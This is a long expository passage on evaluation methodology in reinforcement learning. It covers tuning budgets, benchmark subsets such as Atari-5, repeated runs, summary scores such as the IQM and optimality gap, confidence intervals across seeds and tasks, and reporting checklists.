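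Tuning also changed the ranking of methods. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ when Omi and colleagues replaced the published settings with tuned ones. Most of the gain in score came within 25 to 50 tuning trials, which they suggest as a practical budget. But on continuous control, the ranking kept changing after the scores had levelled off.

Researchers who cannot run that many trials can instead use the median value of each setting across the best 10% of trials from other environments. On 25 environments not used to choose the values, this raised the IQM from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 for full tuning.

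### A whole suite or a fitted subset

A researcher who runs a standard suite in full cannot leave out the tasks on which a method fails, and can easily compare the scores with those in other papers. The main objection is the computing time required. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter estimate in *Atari-5* (2022) that one run of the algorithm Rainbow on all 57 Atari games takes 13,680 GPU-hours. Only one of the 17 algorithms with full results on one public leaderboard came from a group outside Google or DeepMind.

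They therefore looked for a few games that predict the result of the whole suite. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human 100, and fitted this formula to every eligible set of five games:

log₁₀(1 + median over all games) ≈ c₁ log₁₀(1 + score₁) + … + c₅ log₁₀(1 + score₅).

The logarithms stop a few games with very high scores from dominating. The set with the lowest error on algorithms left out of the fit was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

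| Games | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27.4% |
| Best three of the five | 13.7% |
| All five (Atari-5) | 10.4% |
| Ten games (Atari-10) | 7.2% |
| The seven games in the first DQN paper | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game predicts the median better than the seven that DQN's developers used.

No subset of games can preserve every ranking. If two algorithms score the same on the five games but one is better on a sixth, they get the same subset score. The best guarantee available is that an algorithm at least as good as another on every game never gets a lower subset score, which holds for any formula with no negative weights.

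Aitchison and colleagues also applied Atari-5 to the results of a later paper that compared four algorithms. Atari-5 underestimated the algorithms' median scores by 13% to 26% and reversed the order of one pair: C51 and IQN had true medians of 109 and 129 but Atari-5 scores of 96 and 95. With one reversal in six pairs, Kendall's tau was 0.67, and the later paper's main conclusion still held.

A fitted subset can predict the summary score it was fitted to, for algorithms similar to those in the fit. Atari-5 predicts poorly on games where rewards are hard to find, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those games separately. They also provide a second set of three games for tuning, so researchers don't have to tune on the games they report.

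Task difficulty also matters when choosing a subset. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of shortening benchmarks for AI agents. Tasks of medium difficulty predicted the full ranking best, with a mean rank correlation above 0.85, compared with 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest ones. A task that every agent fails does not help rank them. But a new kind of method might stand out on such tasks, so selecting for medium difficulty is better for ranking known methods than for testing a new idea.

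### Tasks picked for their properties

To test a claim about why a method works, a researcher needs tasks that differ in the property the explanation depends on. That property could be whether episodes can end early, how long they last, how dense the rewards are, or where the data comes from. Each of these has changed a result described so far or in the work of Omi and colleagues.

PointMaze, in which a ball has to reach a target, shows the effect of reward density. Each maze has a dense reward that depends on the distance to the target and a sparse reward given only at the target. The same scripted controller collected the datasets for both. In the U-shaped maze, CQL scored 0.71 and ACT 0.46 with the dense reward, while CQL scored 0.05 and ACT 0.61 with the sparse one.

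Omi and colleagues provide broader evidence that a dataset's measurable properties help predict which algorithms will do well on it. They trained a model to recommend three algorithms for a dataset from these properties, and tested it on families of environments it had never seen. The model's recommendations included the best algorithm for 63.2% of datasets, compared with 47.4% for always recommending the three algorithms that were best overall. The source of the data and the average episode length were the most useful properties.

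Freire and colleagues designed their small diagnostic tasks by three criteria: each task should test one thing, be as simple as possible, and belong to a set that covers many abilities. They used the set to examine the effect of adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states to preference-based learning. With the bonus, the method did better on Branching, where the agent must find one correct sequence of choices, but did poorly on ProcGoal, where it must walk to a visible goal. An average over both tasks would have hidden this difference.

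Researchers choose the properties and the tasks themselves, so there is a risk that they will stop when the results look good. They can reduce this risk by writing down the list and the expected results before training.

### Tasks with a known best policy

Nobody knows the highest possible return on the usual robot tasks, so a method can outperform the others and still be far from optimal. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* by first choosing the lowest achievable cost from each state, then constructing dynamics for which it is correct.

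A case with one dimension shows how. Let s be the distance from a target and a the action, and let the next state be f(s) + a, where f is still unknown. Each step costs 0.55s² + 0.9a², and γ is 0.9. Suppose the lowest total cost from s should be s². Then f has to satisfy

s² = 0.55s² + the minimum over a of [0.9a² + 0.9(f(s) + a)²].

The minimum is at a = −f(s)/2, where the bracket equals 0.45f(s)². This leaves f(s)² = s², so f(s) = s is a solution. The best action is then −s/2, which halves the distance at every step. Random noise adds a constant to the cost and leaves the best action unchanged. f(s) = −s also works, so the dynamics are not unique. In higher dimensions, Ibrahim and colleagues use this freedom to add complicated motion without losing the known solution.

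One study tested five algorithms on simulated arms and vehicles. The table gives the mean cost for two of the algorithms as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

| Task | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, random starting positions | 60 | 330 |
| Arm, one fixed starting position | 1,500 | 66 |
| Vehicle | 12,000 | 17 |

TD3 had the lowest cost of the five algorithms with random starts, though its interval overlaps PPO's, and clearly the highest with a fixed start. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked TD3 first with random starts without showing that its cost was about 60 times what was necessary. PPO's lead over TD3 on the vehicle is partly due to longer training.

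For reward learning, these tasks could supply demonstrations from an optimal expert. Their main limitation is that they have quadratic cost functions and Gaussian noise, so they can't represent Hopper's health bonus or falls. Task generators without known optima cover more realistic problems, such as the 6,000 heating and ventilation tasks in *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026).

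### Training length as part of the task

Rankings can change with the amount of training, even on the same tasks. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared Atari algorithms after 100,000 interactions and over training towards 200 million frames. After the short training, a dueling network from 2016 had a median score of 0.23, where 1 is human level. Three newer algorithms, C51, QRDQN and IQN, had median scores of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05, but the order reverses with long training.

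The newer algorithms learn a whole distribution of possible returns, which takes more data than learning an average. Korkmaz supports this explanation with a theoretical result for simpler, linear models. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total return lost over K episodes grows as

d√K + √d × I × K,

where d is the number of features the model learns and I is the error that remains however much data it gets. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes the small model has lost about 4,200 and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes the losses are about 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead.

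The Atari result is less clear-cut than Korkmaz suggests. The dueling network's mean score (0.29) was slightly below C51's (0.31) even after the short training, so its lead depends on using the median or the weakest games. All the algorithms ran with settings from a method built on the dueling network, which may have given that network an advantage.

Korkmaz also objects that the developers of the 100,000-step benchmark chose games on which either their own algorithm or Rainbow did well. Later papers that use the benchmark test on the same games.

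### A worked choice of tasks

Suppose a researcher combines two of the earlier example claims and proposes that, on simulated robots whose episodes end when they fall, the new method's rewards lead to higher true returns than AIRL's because the method fixes the reward's zero point. If that explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when episodes cannot end early. The following set of tasks tests both the advantage and the explanation.

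| Tasks | Reason for including them | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and BipedalWalker | They belong to the class in the claim | Higher return than AIRL |
| Hopper, Walker2d and Ant with early endings switched off | The same robots under a different ending rule | No clear difference |
| HalfCheetah and Swimmer | Their episodes never end early | No clear difference |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | They test the sign of the reward and little else | Close to optimal on both |

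The last row tests whether a method succeeds simply by making every reward positive. Such a method could produce the predicted results in the first three rows, but it would fail EarlyTerm−, where the agent should end the episode at once. For the second row, switching off termination in the ordinary tasks is better than using the seals versions, because seals also adds the robot's position to the observations. Swimmer needs a discount factor near 0.9999, or both methods may score badly for an unrelated reason.

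All the demonstrations would come from trained policies, so the claim would not cover human demonstrations. To cover those too, the researcher could add Adroit's door task and compare its 25 human demonstrations with 25 episodes from the trained policy. The researcher could also record the true return both early in training and at the end, to see whether the order depends on training length.

The first three rows contain nine tasks. Training on four rewards (the new method's, AIRL's, the true reward and a constant +1) with ten seeds each takes 360 runs. Giving the new method and AIRL 25 tuning trials per task takes another 450. If that is too many, the researcher could drop Ant from the first two rows and still have two matched pairs. Dropping the whole second row would save more runs but leave the explanation almost untested, because HalfCheetah and Swimmer differ from the other robots in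 much more than how their episodes end.

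## Tuning, repeated runs and summary scores

In the experiment planned above, the new method and AIRL each get 25 tuning trials on every task. Researchers also tune in other ways, and which method wins can depend on the one they choose. This invented example gives normalised scores for two methods, each with two possible settings.

| Method and setting | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
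| X, setting 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| X, setting 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Y, setting 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Y, setting 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If the researcher picks the best setting for each task, X averages (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90 and Y averages (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so X wins. If each method has to use one setting for both tasks, X averages 0.75 and Y averages 0.80, so Y wins. Y also wins if the researcher tunes on HalfCheetah and tests on Swimmer, where setting 1 gives X 0.2 and Y 0.7. These results are compatible because each supports a claim about a different way of tuning.

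| How the researcher tunes | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|
| Separately on each task | "With this much tuning on the task itself, X does better than Y." |
| One setting for all tasks | "Y has a setting that works better across these tasks than any setting of X." |
| On some tasks, then tests on others | "On a new task of this kind, Y does better without further tuning." |

The first claim is useful to an engineer with a fast simulator and time for hundreds of trials. The last claim matters more to someone whose robot is slow or breaks easily. It is also more relevant to reward learning, because people who need a learned reward usually have no true reward to tune with.

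Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates the score. Suppose ten settings all have a true average return of 1,000, and each estimate has a standard error of 100. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1,150 on average. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the extra 150.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found this effect in a published comparison on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 training steps each. The published results for an algorithm called SUNRISE used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to the baseline, DER, using a dummy setting that changed nothing. The procedure alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

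### One setting for all tasks

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a procedure for finding and testing a single setting:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Convert each score into the share of all runs on that task, across all algorithms and settings, that scored lower.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average across tasks.
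4. Rerun that setting many times with new seeds.

They tested it on six small tasks with four algorithms. DQN and a variant called DeepQ use neural networks, while Q-learning and Expected Sarsa use simpler models. They ran every combination of algorithm, setting and task 250 times and treated the results as each algorithm's true performance. They then simulated 10,000 papers, drawing a few runs from this pool for each. The table shows how often the simulated papers ranked the four algorithms wrongly when settings were tuned separately for each task.

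| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one setting for all six tasks, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers, even with only three tuning runs per combination. The whole experiment takes 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for tuning each task separately with ten runs.

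The comparison is less one-sided than it looks because the table counts mistakes on individual tasks, while the perfect record is for a ranking averaged over six tasks, which is easier to get right. In the single-setting papers, the chosen settings were also rerun 250 times. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives less consistent results on individual tasks.

Using one setting for all tasks also exposes failures that tuning for each task hides. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than a random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

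Tuning on some tasks and testing on all of them was much less stable. With two randomly chosen tuning tasks and three runs per combination, only about 40% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms correctly on all six tasks. DQN's score on Lunar Lander could range from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even four tuning tasks and 100 runs were not enough to reliably separate Q-learning from Expected Sarsa.

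Patterson and colleagues conclude that this design is probably not yet suitable for comparing algorithms. But someone who takes DQN's settings from two tasks and applies them to a third faces the same uncertainty, so the instability is part of the result for any claim about new tasks. The true uncertainty may be even larger, because the six test tasks included the two used for tuning.

They also applied the single-setting procedure to the open question of which kind of noise DDPG should add to its actions. Some researchers use Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random push resembles the previous one, and others use independent Gaussian noise. Across 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with 30 runs per task for each chosen setting, the two did about equally well. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was better on 10 tasks, but by a large margin only on the walker-running task, so a paper that tested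 only on that task would have reported a clear advantage.

### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

The number of settings has grown quickly. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 for DQN, 25 for its successor Rainbow and 41 for DreamerV3, not including the design of the neural networks. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

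sensitivity = average over tasks of the best score on each task − best average score of any single setting.

In the invented example, X's sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and Y's is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, so X gets more of its score from tuning to each task than Y does.

Adkins and colleagues measured this for PPO on five robots simulated in Brax, another physics engine. They tried five values for each of four settings and ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times per task. They did the same for six modified versions of PPO, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. Before averaging across tasks, they rescaled the scores so that the 5th percentile of all results on a task became 0 and the 95th became 1.

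The table shows the reported settings for ordinary PPO on each task, which appear to be the best found. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for acting randomly. A higher λ makes PPO rely more on the rewards it observes and less on its own value estimates. The actor is the policy network and the critic is the network that estimates values.

| Task | λ | Entropy bonus | Actor learning rate | Critic learning rate | Average return during training |
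|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 39 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,312 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,003 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 761 |

Every robot has a different setting. The entropy bonus is 100 times as large for Walker2d as for Hopper, although the two tasks have similar rewards and rules.

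The modified versions rescale some of the numbers that PPO learns from, which many people expected to make it easier to tune. Three of them rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. All three raised both the separately tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more. The best score with a single setting equals the separately tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it must have fallen for those two. They therefore score higher than ordinary PPO when each robot gets its own settings but lower when all five share one setting, just as X does against Y.

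The results changed little when Adkins and colleagues left out any one robot. They limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested and point out that sensitivity depends on the choice of tasks. A researcher could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting does well.

Even a search of 625 combinations can miss a setting that matters. They varied four settings but not the discount factor, and PPO averaged only 33 points on Swimmer. Franceschetti and colleagues traced similarly low scores to a discount factor of 0.99, though Brax's Swimmer may behave differently and the 33 points are an average over all of training. For three of the robots, the best λ was 0.9, the highest value in the search, so a higher one might have done better.

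Plotting performance against the values of one setting can reveal this problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that such plots may miss the best performance. It recommends them for understanding an algorithm, not for finding the settings that produce a record score.

### What a few runs can show

Once a method is well tuned, seeds matter about as much as settings, as Omi and colleagues found. A few runs can be very misleading when an algorithm either succeeds or fails. With one common choice of settings, about 70% of the DQN runs that Patterson and colleagues made on Cartpole scored around 20 points and about 30% scored around 250. The true average is therefore about 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 250 = 89, a score that hardly any single run gets. A researcher who makes three runs will see this:

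| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

Henderson and colleagues' two groups of five TRPO runs, which looked like different algorithms, are a similar case on HalfCheetah.

Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times on each Atari 100k game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers had used three or five runs per game and compared algorithms by their median score across games, without reporting any uncertainty.

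Many of the published medians were far from what the algorithms achieve on average. DER had a lower published score than an algorithm called OTR, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. To find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues compared one algorithm, SPR, with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. They needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement in the median and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

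Some comparisons were misleading because researchers scored their algorithms differently, which more runs would not have corrected. CURL's developers reported the highest of ten evaluations during training, while most researchers report performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers had claimed to beat. For the Procgen games, the researchers estimated how likely a run of a newer algorithm was to beat a run of an older one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC had been reported as an improvement on PLR, but its probability of beating PLR was only 40% to 50%.

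### The mean, the IQM and the optimality gap

A single number for a whole suite can hide some results and exaggerate others. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms have normalised scores above 50, where 1 is human level. A score of 50 on that game alone adds 0.91 to the mean over 55 games. The median avoids this problem, but it depends on only the middle one or two games in the ranking and would not change if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half of the games.

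Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs on all tasks and averages the middle half. They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target score, usually 1.

Take eight runs with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 3.0:

- The mean is 6.7 / 8 = 0.84.
- The IQM leaves out 0, 0.1, 1.0 and 3.0, so it is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65.
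- The optimality gap is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.41.

Changing some of the scores shows what each measure responds to. The last column gives the mean of the worst quarter of runs, another measure that Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

| Scores | Mean | IQM | Optimality gap | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Highest score is 30 instead of 3 | 4.21 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
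| Two lowest scores are both 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The second row shows the advantage of the IQM, which is that one extreme score does not affect it. The third row shows the main objection to it. If the two lowest scores come from the two hardest tasks, a method that fails completely on those tasks has the same IQM as one that makes real progress on them.

For this reason, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) chose the plain mean for their benchmark in *JAXOLOTL*, where one policy learns to follow many instructions written in a formal logic. They did not want to discard poor results on difficult tasks as outliers. The mean suits their main measure, the share of attempts in which the policy completes the task. A success rate can't exceed 1, so no single task can dominate the mean as James Bond does.

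The same reasoning applies to reward learning on the MuJoCo robots. Policies there seldom score far above the expert, so a mean of normalised scores is unlikely to be distorted, and a failure on one robot may be the most important result. For Atari, the interquartile mean (IQM) is safer, but it should be reported with the optimality gap or the lowest quarter of scores.

### An interval for the same tasks

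Agarwal and colleagues also recommend giving every summary score a confidence interval, calculated with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, the bootstrap randomly draws as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so the same run can be drawn more than once. It then calculates the summary score from the drawn runs and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval.

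Suppose three runs score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on HalfCheetah and three score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on Walker2d, for a mean of 0.60. Drawing three scores with replacement from each task might give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 for HalfCheetah and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 for Walker2d, for a mean of 0.67. Another draw will usually give a slightly different mean.

On Atari 100k, these intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game were often too narrow even with 30 runs, which fits Jordan and colleagues' warning about using few seeds.

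The method assumes that each task has separate runs. In Jaxolotl, each training run produces one policy for all the tasks, so a bad run may lower many scores at once. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore average each policy's scores, then calculate the interval from the ten averages.

Neither interval accounts for a change of tasks. Every draw in the example contains three HalfCheetah runs, three Walker2d runs and no Hopper runs. The interval estimates how much the score would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds on the same tasks. Jackermeier and colleagues describe theirs as "conditional on the fixed benchmark tasks". Many papers use such an interval to support a claim about simulated robots in general, but it provides no evidence for that claim.

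### An interval for new tasks

Suppose a new method scores 20 points higher than the old one on HalfCheetah, 2 points higher on Swimmer and 10 points lower on Walker2d, on a scale where the expert scores 100. Each difference has a standard error of 2. The mean gain is (20 + 2 − 10) / 3 = 4 points.

For these three tasks, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. The standard error of the mean is √(2² + 2² + 2²) / 3 = 1.15, and the 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or 1.7 to 6.3. The method is better on average across HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d.

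If the three tasks are instead a random sample from a larger class, the interval also has to account for how much the gains differ between tasks. The standard deviation of the three gains is 15.1, so the standard error of the mean is 15.1 / √3 = 8.7. With only three tasks, the multiplier is 4.30 (from the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The interval is 4 ± 37.5, or about −34 to 42, so the average effect on the larger class could be a large gain or a large loss.

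More seeds would hardly help. For M tasks with N runs each,

(standard error)² = (variance between tasks) / M + (variance between runs) / (M × N).

In the example, the first term is about 74.7 and the second about 1.3. With infinitely many runs the second term would disappear, but the interval would still be about −33 to 41. More tasks reduce both terms. If the mean gain and the spread stayed the same, the interval would shrink as follows:

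| Number of tasks | 95% interval for the average gain on the wider class |
|---|---|
| 3 | −34 to 42 |
| 10 | −7 to 15 |
| 20 | −3 to 11 |
| 57 | 0 to 8 |

Using the narrow interval for the wider claim leads to many false results. Suppose the method's gains average zero across the whole class but vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 15. If many researchers each tested it on three randomly chosen tasks, with a standard error of 2 on each, about 80% of their narrow intervals would exclude zero, and half of those would favour the new method.

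Agarwal and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples tasks as well as runs, mainly for experiments with one or two runs per task. On 55 Atari games, it gave much wider intervals than resampling runs alone. It works poorly with very few tasks because it can't produce a result outside the observed range. For the three robots, it gives an interval of roughly −10 to 20, about 40% as wide as the one from the t distribution.

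### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists recognised this problem decades ago in experiments on language. Suppose participants respond faster to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Testing more participants can show that the difference holds for these six words, but the researcher usually wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* uses these words to make the same point about brain imaging. It credits the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman with observing, over 50 years earlier, that many language studies would have little scientific value if their conclusions applied only to the words tested.

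In 1973, Herbert Clark named the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed-effect analysis supports conclusions only about the items tested, while a random-effect analysis treats them as a sample from a larger population. According to *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999), Clark's critique profoundly changed how psychologists analysed such experiments over the next two decades. In reinforcement learning, seeds correspond to the participants and tasks to the words.

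Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* to measure the error rates of statistical tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among participants or among words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when one kind of variation was small, so they could miss real effects.

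Yarkoni (2022) extends the criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample, but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise across them. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly increase the number of false positives and lead to broad verbal conclusions that have little to do with the statistics.

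Reinforcement learning researchers often reply that a formula for random samples doesn't apply because nobody drew the benchmark tasks at random. They are right that the tasks weren't drawn at random, since the field has no agreed population of tasks. The interval of −34 to 42 is therefore not a literal 95% interval for "simulated robots". It could be too narrow if the three tasks are more alike than tasks in the wider class, and no formula can correct for a researcher who chose tasks on which the method does well.

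But the reply doesn't justify using the narrow interval for a general claim, because without random sampling the researcher has less basis for generalising. The narrow interval remains valid for HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, while the wide one roughly indicates how much the average depends on which tasks are in the set.

Leaving out one task at a time gives similar information without assuming a population of tasks. The mean gain in the example rises from 4 to 11 without Walker2d and falls to −4 without HalfCheetah. In the second case, the interval for the two remaining tasks is −6.8 to −1.2, so the new method is clearly worse than the old one on those tasks.

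## Reporting a result so that the claim fits the tasks tested

In the three-robot example above, an abstract that reported only the average gain of 4 points would be accurate, but many readers would take it as a claim about simulated robots in general. Several guides and conference checklists are meant to prevent such misreadings. They cover seeds and tuning thoroughly, but the choice of tasks in much less detail.

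### How software settings change an Atari game

Researchers describe their algorithms in terms of MDPs but test them on software, and Castro argues that they need to be more precise about how the MDPs correspond to the software. Castro's example is the Arcade Learning Environment, where several settings affect how the agent interacts with the original Atari game.

| Setting | Usual choice | Effect on the task |
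|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 4 | The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the game repeats it in between |
| Frame stacking | 4 | The agent sees about the last quarter of a second, not just the current image |
| Action set | Only the actions that differ in that game | Phoenix has 8 actions instead of 18 |
| Idle start | Up to 30 random idle steps | A game that would always start the same way starts differently each time |
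| Reward clipping | Between −1 and 1 | Scoring 1 point and scoring 1,000 points earn the agent the same reward |
| Loss of a life | Depends on the library | The episode ends or continues |

Castro varied the frame skip, frame stacking, action set and life-loss rule while training DQN, with five seeds each, and found that each can have a large effect on the score. Frame skip also interacts with the discount factor. At 60 frames per second and γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value in 4.6 seconds if the agent acts on every fourth frame, but in 1.2 seconds if it acts on every frame.

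The rule for losing a life affects the learning target in the same way as a fall in Hopper. If losing a life ends the episode, the target includes no reward from the remaining lives. Dopamine and Gymnasium continue the episode by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end it. Two researchers who run "DQN on Breakout" with default settings may therefore be training on different tasks without realising it.

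Castro also compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on several subsets of the games, using the IQM and five seeds per game. The ranking of the two algorithms could change with the subset. The comparison shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one would happen with a typical choice of games.

The paper makes six recommendations:

1. State how the software corresponds to the MDP, including the settings above.
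2. Report the discount factors for training and for scoring, and score all methods with the same one.
3. Report how long training lasted and why. The standard Atari length of 200 million frames is 500 times that of Atari 100k.
4. Name the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing, ideally with no overlap, and compare methods only on the test tasks.
5. Pay less attention to average scores and more to each game.
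6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, diverse, easy to extend and free of experimenter's bias.

The first two recommendations would require authors to disclose the differences between the two Hoppers and the mismatch that spoils training on Swimmer. The fifth would reveal the loss hidden by an average gain, but with 57 games and a 95% interval for each, two identical methods would appear to differ on about three games by chance.

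None of the six covers why authors chose each task or which tasks they dropped. The sixth comes closest, but it concerns the quality of a suite.

### A comparison that changed when others repeated it

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide by Andrew Patterson, Samuel Neumann, Martha White and Adam White, includes a case study of what a paper can leave out. They tried to reproduce a well-known result in which SAC clearly beat DDPG on HalfCheetah. They ran each method 30 times, compared with five in the original experiment.

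| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Followed the procedure in the original paper | SAC's average was lower than published, and its runs varied more |
| Added 10,000 random actions at the start, an option in the code that the paper did not mention | SAC's average closely matched the published one |
| Kept only the best five of 30 seeds | The spread between runs came much closer to the published one too |
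| Gave DDPG tuned settings and a different kind of exploration noise | Without the random start, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better |

The case study calls picking seeds bad practice and does it only to see whether it could explain the published figures, which does not prove that the original researchers did it. The case study also reports a possible bug in the older DDPG code, which could treat the time limit as a termination, but it could not determine whether the original experiment used that code. It covers only HalfCheetah, so it does not test SAC's lead on other robots. But readers of the original paper could not have known that SAC's lead on HalfCheetah depended on an unreported option and a poorly tuned competing algorithm.

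The guide is more direct than Castro about the choice of tasks. More environments are not automatically better, and researchers who want to add one should first ask why they need it. A new algorithm probably won't win in every environment, so the paper should report its bad results along with the good ones. The guide also warns against rerunning an experiment, possibly on different environments each time, until the new algorithm wins.

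Choosing which tasks to report after seeing the results can make a new method look better than it is. If two methods are equally good, and each is equally likely to lead on any given task, the new method will lead on all of three tasks fixed in advance 12.5% of the time. If the researcher instead tries eight tasks and reports the best three, the new method will lead on all three 86% of the time. Running more seeds would not help, because the new method could really be better on each of the three tasks reported.

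Even a deliberate choice of tasks can mislead. The guide cites work on Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. Researchers were developing methods that count how often the agent has visited each state. Because they concentrated on these games, they missed that simple random exploration did better than their methods across the whole suite.

### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. In the 2026 version, authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or "not applicable", including whether the main claims reflect the paper's scope. Under the guidance, the claims should match how far the results "can be expected to generalize". The same wording appears in NeurIPS (2022).

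Other questions cover how authors chose their hyperparameters, which version of a dataset or program they used, and what variation their error bars represent. For most robot experiments, the answer to the last question would be "random seeds only", and readers would then know that the interval leaves out differences between tasks. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* goes further on tuning and asks for the range of every hyperparameter and the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

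The NeurIPS checklist has no question about why authors chose their tasks. It does have one about whether the project needed more computing than the paper reports, for example for failed experiments. An author who ran experiments on the Hopper task and left them out of the paper would have to answer yes, but could do so without naming the task.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference comes closer, with instructions telling reviewers that a paper should explain why it used each environment and what the researchers learned from it (RLC, 2025). But this advice appears in a list of complaints reviewers should avoid, as a reply to "Environments are too simple!". RLC does not include a missing explanation among the errors it asks reviewers to look for.

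The same list dismisses the complaint "Not enough environments!" on the grounds that no current algorithm is general. This is reasonable for a paper that claims only what happened on its own tasks. If it claims more, a reviewer can still object, because RLC treats overclaiming as a major error. Authors must list their contributions on a cover page, and reviewers check the evidence for each one. RLC also warns against tuning only the new method, and following that advice could have revealed the problem with DDPG.

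### Has reporting improved?

The number of seeds used has probably risen a little. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer, and that some averaged only their best runs. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues described three to ten runs as common. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten. But these samples are not comparable, and a single new benchmark is weak evidence about ordinary papers.

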